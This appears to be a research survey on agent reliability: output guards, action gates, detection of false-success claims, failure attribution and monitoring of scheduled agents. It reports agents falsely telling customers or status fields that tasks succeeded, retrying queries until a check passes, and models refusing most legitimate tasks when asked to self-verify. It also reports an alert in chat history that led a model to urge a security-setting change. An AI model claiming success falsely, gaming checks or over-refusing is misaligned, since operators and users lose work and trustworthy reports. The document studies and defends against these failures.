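| None | No | Model | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Judge advises | No | Model | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge's verdict blocks | No | Harness | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge advises | Yes | Model | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Warning | Yes | Model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to give no count | Yes | Model | 18.2% | 83.5% |
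| Judge's verdict blocks | Yes | Harness | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| SilentGuard | Yes | Harness | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Blocking had almost no effect when the judge saw only the suspect reply, because the reply gave it no reason for suspicion. When given the test results, the judge flagged 82.4% of faulted runs and 13.9% of clean ones. When these flags were only advisory, 71.2% of answers were still wrong, and the agent reported the flagged count anyway in 77.4% of flagged runs.

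The agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Those answers still count as wrong in the grading, although a director who reads "the API's consistency check failed" next to the number is better off than one who sees only the number.

Agents seem to treat a number as required. Telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the reduced rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. An operator who has tested one model might find a warning and this permission sufficient, but would have to test again after every change of model. With SilentGuard, no open model gave more than 4% wrong answers.

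Hiding the failed count also matters. In a variant that left it visible and accepted only checked counts, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and the rate was 24.8% for one model. In about half of those cases, the agent kept sending new queries until one passed the test, then reported that query's count.

### Results for stronger models

Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers in 89.4%, 62.3% and 59.0% of faulted runs without a guard. Sol did worst in these runs although it was the most accurate of the three when the API worked. This may be because a capable agent sends the right query and faithfully reports whatever the API returns. With SilentGuard, the three models gave wrong answers in 0.0%, 0.2% and 1.4% of faulted runs.

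Warnings worked well for Sol, which answered wrongly 11.3% of the time after a warning and 2.3% with permission to give no count. Terra and Luna still answered wrongly 35.9% and 45.1% of the time with both the warning and the permission.

Dip and colleagues also told the models to run the test themselves. The GPT-5.6 models then gave only 4.5% wrong answers, but their correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused most of the tasks. When the harness ran the same test, they answered 98.1% of the fault-free tasks correctly. So a good check can become nearly useless if an operator relies on a prompt to make the model run it. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may handle the instruction better.

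### What withholding costs

When a fault was present, SilentGuard led to "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs, and correct counts fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. An operator has to weigh the lost correct answers against the wrong answers SilentGuard prevents, and the balance depends on how often the API is faulty.

If faults occurred in a quarter of tasks, unguarded agents would answer 90% of all tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67%, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Per 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would reduce wrong answers from about 220 to 22, but correct answers only from about 680 to 650.

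Dip and colleagues used the faulted runs to calculate how harmful a wrong answer must be for withholding answers to be worthwhile. For the six faults in this benchmark, it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold was higher for tasks that ask for a list of records. With faults that nobody had considered when designing the checks, withholding reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but also reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. A wrong list would then have to do about twice as much harm as a correct one does good for withholding to be worthwhile.

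Faulted runs also averaged 18.9 seconds, compared with 9.2, and used nearly three times as much text. The extra ten seconds hardly matter for a report that runs before anyone arrives at work.

A simpler check gave better results when the agent could correct its own request. In the tests on real APIs whose documentation misnamed a filter, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The improvement came from checking each parameter name against the API's published list, not from the count test. The name check alone left 21.0% wrong. It rejects the call before it runs and returns the permitted names, so the agent can often fix the call. Most of the remaining errors were on APIs that expect filters inside a search string, where there is no parameter name to correct.

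Checking names against a list doesn't detect wrong values, so when the documentation gave a date in the wrong format, every answer was still wrong. SilentGuard also changes a filter's value to see whether the count changes, which cut wrong answers to 20.0%. However, the agent gave a correct count in only 2.9% of cases and no count in the other 77.1%.

### Faults that pass the test

After finalizing the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults and ran the harness on 216 counting tasks without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement than on the faults they had designed it for. Correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

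All 53 remaining wrong answers came from faults that kept the counts consistent. In one, the server matched word stems, so a filter for one word also counted records with related words. The "not" query left out the same extra records, so the counts still added up. The researchers also built an API to return false counts that were consistent with each other, and the test caught only 2.8% of these counts. Only a separate source could reveal such errors, as with the Friday orders that never reached the database.

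### Why automatic repair is risky

A harness could try to correct a count that fails its check instead of withholding it. Dip and colleagues tested a version that recalculated the count by other routes and released the new number if it passed the check. On the six original faults, this looked far better than withholding, with 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong. On the six new faults, it released 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks, including 49 that the harness had recalculated and marked as verified.

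The repair sends its queries to the same faulty API, and the check shows only that the answers agree with each other. For example, a database may spread its records over several machines and leave out one that responds too slowly. If every query in the recount misses the same machine, the counts add up but the total is too low. A failed check is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a number is right, especially if the software tried several routes until a number passed.

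Training a model to make repairs had a similar result. Before any training, a small model gave wrong answers in 72.8% of runs with two unfamiliar faults. That rate fell to 6.1% after the model was trained to refuse when the harness warned it, but rose to 90.0% when it was trained to repair the count instead.

### Actions that may already have happened

Repeating a call is the simplest repair. On ToolMaze faults that affected only a tool's first reply, sending every call twice and using the second reply gave a task success rate of 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. Dip and colleagues had predicted otherwise; of the 39 predictions they wrote down before their main experiments, 26 held. But sending every call twice also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

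*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a harness that, after a timeout, checks whether the intended change has taken place. The check returns "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the harness repeats the call only after a "no", using the same idempotency key. In a simulator, an agent had to either activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%.

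These gains probably overstate what a sensible agent would get from the harness, because agents in the comparison group were prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs of one model. The success measure can't have counted every duplicate as a failure, since the customer task reached 100% success while a fifth of the runs contained duplicates.

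A separate test at a medium fault level suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, with duplicates in 20%. Those that checked and then retried succeeded in about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. The difference may be chance, but a plausible explanation is that some systems take a while to show a change, so a harness that checks too early repeats an action that worked. For a payment, it may be wiser to stop and alert the operator than to retry.

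### Blocking a forbidden change

Some tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks the company's rules. *Reason Less, Verify More*, by Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), tests a remedy with simulated airline customers. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. The researchers wrote four gates, short programs that read the database before a change and refuse any call that breaks a rule, giving the reason. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a larger repeat of the same tasks. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%.

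Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. Operators should therefore measure each rule separately, because a good average can hide a rule that mostly blocks legitimate work. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, adding gates did not improve results.

Stopping a bad action doesn't finish the task. In one case the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The gates also let a call through if their code crashes, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

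A harness can instead judge the whole task at the end. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested this with simulated shop customers in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*. A fresh call to the agent's own model read up to the last eight messages, without access to the database, and accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs and 16 of 92 correct ones, for less than a cent per run. Wrongly accepted results made up 57.21% of runs without this check and 20.96% with it. The judge that checked catalogue counts achieved almost nothing without extra evidence, so the shop conversations probably contained visible signs of failure, such as a request the agent never dealt with.

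The agent may already have issued a refund or cancelled an order before that verdict. Rejecting the result can stop a false confirmation from reaching the customer, but someone still has to reverse the change.

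## Studies of recorded runs: detecting false success and finding the failed step

After a run ends, it is too late to withhold its answer, but the trace and the database remain. Researchers use them to detect false successes and to find the step where a failed run went wrong. Both uses assume that the trace is genuine, but a harness's own record may not be.

### How often agents claim work they did not do

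Advani's 9,876 customer-service runs come from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, which simulates the customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents, built on models from eight families, left the database in the correct state in 8,146 runs and failed the other 1,730.

To learn what the agents had told customers in the failed runs, Advani searched their closing messages for set phrases. "Has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

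| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

About one in ten of all airline and retail runs therefore ended in a false success. The share of failures that were false successes varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length, but Advani found that it used its reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

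A person who reviewed 200 of the failed runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But a failing score means only that the final database was wrong somewhere. If an agent cancelled a booking against the airline's rules and then truthfully reported the cancellation, the phrase search would still label the run a false success. So the share of claims about actions that never happened may be lower than the table suggests.

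AppWorld, a test built around everyday apps for email, payments and music, can be checked for false success without a phrase search, because its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani left out two agent designs that always wrote "success", as well as runs that ended without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, 75.8% had the status "success". That rate applies only to these runs, not to AppWorld as a whole, and the models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old. According to the published counts, the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false.

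### Why the telecom figure is so low

In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the company's records. In the telecom test, the simulated customer can check for itself whether the phone works. If the agent says it has fixed the problem, the customer may immediately reply that the phone still has no signal, and the agent then has to keep trying or transfer the customer to a person.

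Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has one such domain and it produced 15 false successes. The phrase search may also explain part of the gap, since many of its phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders, and a claim such as "your mobile data is working again" matches none of them. But even if every ambiguous telecom message were a missed false claim, telecom's share would be only 21%, less than half the airline's.

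### Model judges and word counts

Advani compared detectors of false success by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

Five models, each given five different prompts, judged 295 of the tau2-bench runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when it was not shown the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the official task specification, including the expected actions. A much simpler classifier, which weighs the words and word pairs in the closing message, scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

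On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54, while a classifier that read only the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95. These scores matter less to an operator because they measure how well a detector separates false successes from failures the agent reported, which the status field already does. An operator needs to know which runs marked "success" really succeeded, and the AppWorld test included no genuine successes.

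Advani's explanation is that judges treat signs of completion as proof that the task is complete. On tau2-bench, three judges scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for runs with confident closing phrases than for runs with phrases admitting failure. On AppWorld, they seemed to treat a long series of calls as progress, even when the agent had only read data.

The closing message can't fully explain the judges' errors on tau2-bench, because hiding it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The judges are older models, and newer ones may do better.

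A judge's instructions also affect how well it detects faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk, including some that left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these hidden faults. It could not have detected the faults from what it was given, so a fair test has to subtract how often it flags the same runs without them. When the judge was given every step, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher with a hidden fault than without one, and 100 points higher when it was instructed to check each step.

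A judge may also notice a problem without triggering any action. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. The judge's form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so the judge put 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

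### Whether the word classifier only recognises its own labels

Advani selected the tau2-bench false successes by looking for certain phrases in the closing message, which the classifier also reads. Every false success therefore contains one of those phrases, but a genuine success may not, so the classifier could do well just by learning the phrases.

Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the classifier's AUROC by only 0.001. Its AUROC was 0.924 when trained on everything except the closing message, compared with 0.934 when trained on the closing message alone. The AppWorld labels come from the status field and share no text with the call sequences.

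The result without the closing message is the most reassuring, but the same tasks appear to occur in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents usually fail. A stricter test would both hide the closing message and use new tasks, and would compare false successes only with genuine successes that contain the same phrases.

### What a flag is worth

When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Advani's comparison with the best judge, which found 13%, is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of the judge's runs but only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs would find only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes,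 so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is better evidence that the classifier is stronger.

The classifier doesn't transfer easily between domains. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. The wholesaler's weekly job would take about a year to produce even 50 runs, and most of them would presumably be successful. Checking the mail server to see whether the report went out is easier and gives a conclusive answer.

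### Finding the step that caused the failure

Detecting a failed run doesn't tell an engineer what to fix. Failure attribution means naming the step, or the agent in a team, that caused the failure. The usual target is the decisive error, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, define as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They give an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings:

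| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | One agent retrieves a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it |
| 16 | Another agent compares the two top tens, but includes *Wonder Woman 1984* and leaves out *Demon Slayer* |
| 19 | The team answers that the rankings share five films, when the correct number is six |

The wrong answer first appears at step 19, but that step only repeats the count it received. The decisive error is at step 16, and a reader can spot it only by comparing that step with the correct ranking from step 12.

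*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a longer gap between the error and its visible effect. An agent assumes at step 5 that a network setting is 40 without looking it up, and the user doesn't see the wrong result until step 20.

Careful people can disagree about which step to blame. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame a checking step if it should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't. If the film team had included a checker at step 17 and it had missed the mistake, these researchers would have blamed step 17. Their annotators, choosing steps independently, had an agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *CatchBench* (2026) also points out that a run may contain poor steps other than the one marked as decisive. A method that names a different step from the annotators is therefore not always wrong.

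Sometimes the agent's behaviour did not cause the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed tool-use runs for this reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out faults in the grading software and the environment before blaming the agent.

### How often models name the right step

Research on this task began with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The best scores at the time were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

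TRAIL, a 2025 project, provides traces in which people marked the errors and sorted them by type. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) reports that models did badly at finding these errors. AgenTracer, also from 2025, trained a small model specifically for attribution. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes its training data as about 2,500 failed runs with the faulty step marked.

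By October 2026, DeFA, a method from Deng and colleagues, had identified the exact failed step in 52.7% of Who&When cases. It maps which steps used the results of which others, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. Most of the progress since the first study seems to come from such methods. Three 2026 models given each whole run at once identified the exact step in only 15% to 18% of cases.

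The simple method may be enough for an engineer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway. It came within three steps of the error in 61% to 73% of runs, compared with 69% to 72% for DeFA. But many of these runs are short, so three steps in either direction can cover much of a run.

The failed step is harder to find in long runs. Averaged over five models, Jiang and colleagues' method found the exact step in 44% of the shorter Who&When runs and 27% of the longer ones. More capable models were not reliably better at finding it.

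Scores also depend heavily on where the errors came from:

| Test set | Source of the errors | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in the first study (May 2025) | The agents' own mistakes | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA in 2026 | The agents' own mistakes | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | The agents' own mistakes | 30.3% |
| CodeTraceBench, 208 coding runs | The agents' own mistakes | 22.6% |
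| Who&When Pro, DeFA on 300 runs | Planted by researchers | 80.3% |

Chen and colleagues' 30.3% on TraceElephant, their benchmark, comes from a model that was also given the correct answer to each task. Operators usually don't have that answer, and without it the figure was 26.1%. The CodeTraceBench figure is from *VERSE* (2026) and counts a match with any step that a person had flagged as correct identification. Picking steps at random would have scored 9.7%.

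### Planted errors are easier to find

*ReCast* (2026) explains how researchers built Who&When Pro. They planted one error in each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure without judging it afterwards.

But planting an error can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word classifier that scores each step on its own. They tested it on runs by two of the benchmark's agent systems. From the agents' written reasoning, it found 100% of the planted errors in the first system and 95% in the second. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 59% in the first system. That system's agents also wrote no reasoning after the planted step. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when reasoning was added to the later steps.

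Judges without such training lost at most 9 points, so DeFA's 80.3%, which also comes from models without that training, doesn't necessarily depend on this trick. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Either way, scores on planted errors are a poor basis for choosing a tool. On another benchmark, the word classifier scored 65.7% on planted errors, against 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural ones, against 54.5% for GPT-4.1.

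Omitted steps are hard to locate exactly because the trace has no entry for them. *VERSE* deleted a decisive edit from coding runs, and its software named the exact position in only 4.4% of cases but came within one step in 87.8%, usually by naming the message just after the gap. The wholesaler's agent also omitted a step when it didn't request the second page of orders.

### Causes that the log leaves out

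Companies often log less than these benchmarks provide. Chen and colleagues' model identified the exact step that failed in 30% of runs when given everything each agent had received, but in 17% when given only what the agents had written. They estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a log models need to find a faulty step. In its simulated workflows, an early step picks a valid reference to the wrong record, later steps work correctly on that record, and a final check reveals the mistake. With the full log, five recent models identified the faulty step in 34% to 97% of runs. With only the general-purpose fields that fit the OpenTelemetry format, they still detected nearly every failure but identified the faulty step in at most 0.5% of runs. They almost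 always identified the later step that updated the wrong record instead. Removing only the early step's choice of reference from the full log reduced accuracy to zero for every model.

The same five models that scored high with full logs did worse on natural failures. On TraceElephant, they named the right step in only 10% to 24% of runs.

Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs with different causes but identical visible logs. By the same logic as Zhao's lemma about audit logs, the only sound answer is that the evidence is insufficient. On the more detailed of these logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single cause every time, though their instructions allowed them to decline. Claude Opus 5 named a single cause in 12.5% of cases, and in none when it was told to rule out the alternatives first. A confident diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the log contains the cause.

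### Replay as a test of cause

Whether a step was the decisive error depends on what would have happened if it had been right, and a reader of the trace can only guess at that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should support the claim by restoring the state just before the suspected cause, changing only that cause, and letting the same agent continue.

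To test whether failing to request the second page caused the wrong Monday total, an engineer could restore the run to the point where the agent had received 100 orders, insert that request, and see whether the agent then reports $48,750. She would also need to replay the run without the change, a control that *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls a placebo. If the agent gave the right total in nine of ten corrected replays and one of ten unchanged ones, the missing request would account for most of the failure.

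Comparing corrected replays with unchanged ones can change a study's conclusion. In one of the seven settings that *MASIF* (2026) tested, where agents solved mathematics problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed without any correction, and correcting the suspected step brought no clear further benefit. In four of the seven settings, corrections rescued substantially more runs than unchanged replays.

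The restored state must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a tool failure rate of 5%, and in 20 cases at a rate of 20%. The saved state lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The mismatch never changed a final result, and no language model took part, so the test doesn't show how much such errors would mislead an engineer replaying a real agent.

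Replay has so far improved attribution only a little. When Chen and colleagues let a model rerun the system from the steps it suspected, the model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. Replay is also harder outside a benchmark. To replay the Monday run, the wholesaler would need a copy of the order database from seven that morning and an email tool that doesn't send the director another report each time.

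## Reports from deployed and scheduled agents

A job that never starts leaves no trace to replay. Most of the evidence about such jobs, and about messages that never arrive, comes from people who run agents and write down what went wrong. Their reports are more useful for learning how unattended jobs fail than for estimating how often they fail.

### Fixed times and periodic wake-ups

A scheduler can start an agent in two ways. A fixed-time job starts at a set moment, such as Monday at 07:00, with an instruction for that occasion. A periodic wake-up, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, starts the agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent then reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing, so it can wake up on time and still miss a task.

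In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on rented servers and found both mechanisms buggy. Scheduled tasks "frequently failed to fire", and some agents had no working fixed-time jobs for the first few days. An upgrade on February 10, 2026 fixed part of the problem. A person often had to notice the failure and restart the job, or message the agent to check its email. The word "frequently" doesn't give a failure rate, and it describes early versions of one program. But these agents had twenty researchers interacting with them, and a missed job at the wholesaler could go unnoticed because nobody is watching at seven in the morning.

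Periodic wake-ups also depend on the model's judgment, which Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested with eight models. In a simulated week, each agent had to carry on with everyday activities and do 81 postponed tasks at the right moment. The score, F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions taken when nothing was due:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

The best setup let agents switch a periodic reminder on or off. It scored 65.1%, about what an agent would score if it did 50 tasks on time, missed 31 and acted wrongly 23 times. The setup with an automatic reminder every 30 minutes scored 57.8%, because agents often acted when nothing was due. It caught only 15.8% of the tasks whose cue appeared somewhere the agent had to look, such as an inbox, and no other setup caught more. An operator who already knows when a report is due can avoid this problem with a fixed-time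 job.

### Who keeps the clock

Some agent programs let the agent run its own schedule. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes how this failed for a group of coding agents. Their loops stopped without notice when a session needed permission, hit a usage limit or lost its instructions because the conversation had grown too long. Anderson would wake up to find that every agent had been idle for hours.

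Anderson then built Hive, which leaves scheduling to the operating system. Ordinary Linux programs start the agents, check for crashed ones every ten seconds and restart them. Each agent does its assigned work and goes back to waiting. Anderson reports that the loops no longer stopped, but wrote the account after about a week of use.

An experiment with simulated weeks partly supports the change. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose how long to sleep with agents that used scheduled triggers. On two tasks that required a web browser, the sleeping agents sometimes skipped entire days, and scheduled triggers gave better results across the eight models. In a daily news task, one sleeping agent worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks and tried to deliver everything on the last day.

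Scheduled triggers did worse on a forecasting task, where agents woke more often and kept pushing their forecasts towards certainty. They also didn't guarantee useful work. One agent woke at every trigger but did nothing, and another postponed its notifications to wait for more comments. The experiment simulated the clock, so it tested how the agents behaved but not whether a real scheduler fires.

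Some jobs don't need an agent. The agent program SemaClaw (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers four kinds of scheduled task: a fixed message, a script, an agent, and a script that gathers data for an agent to interpret. The first two don't call a model. The wholesaler's weekly total is arithmetic, so a script could produce it. The company would need an agent only if the director also wanted an explanation of the change since last week.

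In *Springdrift*, Brady (2026) describes an agent program that displays a notice when a scheduled job starts, completes or fails. The scheduler also skips jobs once the agent has used up its hourly allowance, by default 20 unattended work cycles or 500,000 tokens (the units of text that models process). Brady doesn't list a notice for skipped jobs, so a user might have to notice that the "started" notice is missing.

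| Design | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | The operating system starts and restarts agents | Builder's report after about one week |
| Springdrift | Users see job events | Builder's report on one installation over 23 days, with no separate test of this feature |
| SemaClaw | Simple jobs run without a model | Design description |
| Scheduled triggers in ReLiveGym | Agents wake at set times instead of choosing how long to sleep | Measured over simulated weeks, with three to six runs per setup |

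### How to detect a run that never happened

If the computer that runs the scheduler is off, none of these designs can report it. The usual engineering remedy is to have every run send a signal to a monitor on another machine. For a run due at time *t* with a grace period *g*, the monitor raises an alarm at *t* + *g* if the signal hasn't arrived, so the job doesn't have to report its own failure.

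Suppose the Monday report usually takes three minutes, the slowest run so far took twelve, and the director needs the total for a meeting at 08:00. The monitor could raise an alarm if it hasn't received "started" by 07:05 or "delivered" by 07:20. A much earlier delivery deadline would cause false alarms on slow days, while a much later one would leave the operator too little time to fix the problem before the meeting.

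On one Monday the "started" signal arrives at 07:00, but at 07:20 there is still no "delivered". A monitor that expected only the first signal would show a healthy job all morning. With both signals, the operator gets an alarm 40 minutes before the meeting. A third signal, "finished", which the harness sends when the agent has written its answer, would narrow down the cause:

| Signals received by 07:20 | Likely problem | First thing to check |
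|---|---|---|
| None | The job never started, or the machine is offline | The scheduler and the machine |
| Started | The run crashed, got stuck or is waiting for permission | The trace |
| Started, finished | The report exists but did not go out | The email or chat settings |
| Started, finished, delivered | None that the monitor can detect, though the total may be wrong | Nothing, unless another check fails |

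Each signal should contain the date of the run it belongs to, or a late signal from a rerun of last week's job could hide this week's failure. It should also come from ordinary code, because a model can write "delivered" without having sent anything.

Hive has a related check for agents that run all day. Every 20 minutes, software checks when each agent's status file last changed and replaces any agent whose file is too old. It alerts a person after repeated failed restarts. A recently changed file is evidence that the agent is running, but not that a particular report was sent.

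Someone also has to specify which runs the monitor should expect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs and one human operator. One new job was finished, tested and added to the official job list, but it never ran because nobody had added the line scheduling it on the computer. A check before deployment missed the problem because it searched for only one of two possible warnings, and the installation script could report success even when the computer had rejected the schedule. The job left no log to search for errors.

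Wu's remedy is a program that regularly compares the official list with the computer's actual schedule. An outside monitor could use the same list to determine which signals it should receive, so nobody would have to remember to register each job twice.

### Alarms that fail too

Monitors and alerts can also fail silently. In Wu's system, the monitoring program crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it. It now keeps updating a small file, and a separate job can check the file's age to see whether the program is still running.

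On another occasion the gateway, which carries messages between the agent and the user, was down for nine hours and three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program wrote a warning to its log without alerting anyone. A third restarted the gateway and reported success without checking that it worked. Wu concluded that an alert must travel by a route that doesn't depend on the component that failed. If the wholesaler's email stops working, for example, the alarm about the missing email has to arrive by text message or phone.

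An alert can also cause trouble if the agent reads it. One of Wu's alerts ended up in the assistant's chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a computer security setting. Wu now removes alerts from the conversation before sending it to the model.

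The simplest test of an alarm is to cause the failure it is meant to detect. Wu breaks each rule to see whether its check fires. This revealed 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The wholesaler could switch off the 07:00 job one Monday and see who gets an alert.

### When silence has two meanings

An agent that wakes every 30 minutes could send 48 messages a day saying that nothing needs attention. To avoid this, OpenClaw has the model reply "HEARTBEAT_OK" and then suppresses that reply. Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, has a similar marker, "[SILENT]", for scheduled jobs. According to Nous Research's *cron troubleshooting*, Hermes also sends nothing when a job produces no output. A user who gets no message can't tell whether nothing needed attention, the model returned an empty answer or the job never ran.

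In Wu's system, this mechanism silenced the assistant for 13 hours. The agent had saved notes about a completed task in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which OpenClaw treats as instructions for its periodic wake-ups. From then on, the model answered every message from the user with the code for "nothing to report". The gateway removed the code each time, so the user received no replies even though each component did what its programmers intended.

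It is reasonable to hide routine messages from the user, but not from the monitor. The harness can still send the monitor a "ran, nothing to report" signal after each wake-up, and the monitor can raise an alarm if that signal stops. There is little reason to suppress a weekly report. If the company had no orders, the email should state that the query ran and found none, so that a missing email always means a fault.

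Diagnostic tools can also fail to distinguish a blocked check from one that found nothing. Wu's backups to an external drive failed for 60 days, the longest silent failure in the study. The operating system was blocking both the backup program and the tools Wu used to investigate the failure. Those tools returned empty output, which the software recorded as normal. They now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

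### Duplicate runs and delivery receipts

Trying to recover from a missed run can produce two reports. Suppose the laptop is asleep at 07:00, and the operator responds to the alarm by running the job on another machine at 07:15. When the laptop wakes at 09:00, its scheduler runs the job it missed. If a customer cancelled an order between the two runs, the director has two different totals for the same week and no indication of which to use.

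The harness can avoid sending the same report twice by checking a shared record before it sends anything. The record identifies each run by job and date, which together serve as an idempotency key, and shows whether that run's report has gone out. The harness should still send a deliberate correction, with a note that it replaces the earlier email.

Agents that share a list of work need a similar record. In Hive, an agent claims an item before starting, and the others skip it. Hermes uses a lock so that two rounds of its scheduler can't overlap. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* specifies that each occurrence of a recurring job runs at most once. Under an at-most-once rule, a run that crashes halfway may not be retried, which makes an alarm for missed runs more important.

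Automatic repair of the schedule can also create duplicates. Wu at first let the comparison program correct any difference it found between the official list and the actual schedule. The two recorded one job differently, so the program added a duplicate entry, and the problem came back three times. Wu then restricted the program's audits to reporting differences.

A delivery receipt should come from as close to the reader as possible. When an agent emails a report, the model's statement that it sent the email is the weakest evidence. A successful call to the email tool is better, and the mail server's record of delivery is better still. Hermes keeps a run open until it has recorded both the output and the handover for delivery, though a handover shows only that the next system accepted the message. Nous Research states that the scheduler looks for unfinished runs at every round, even after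 a restart.

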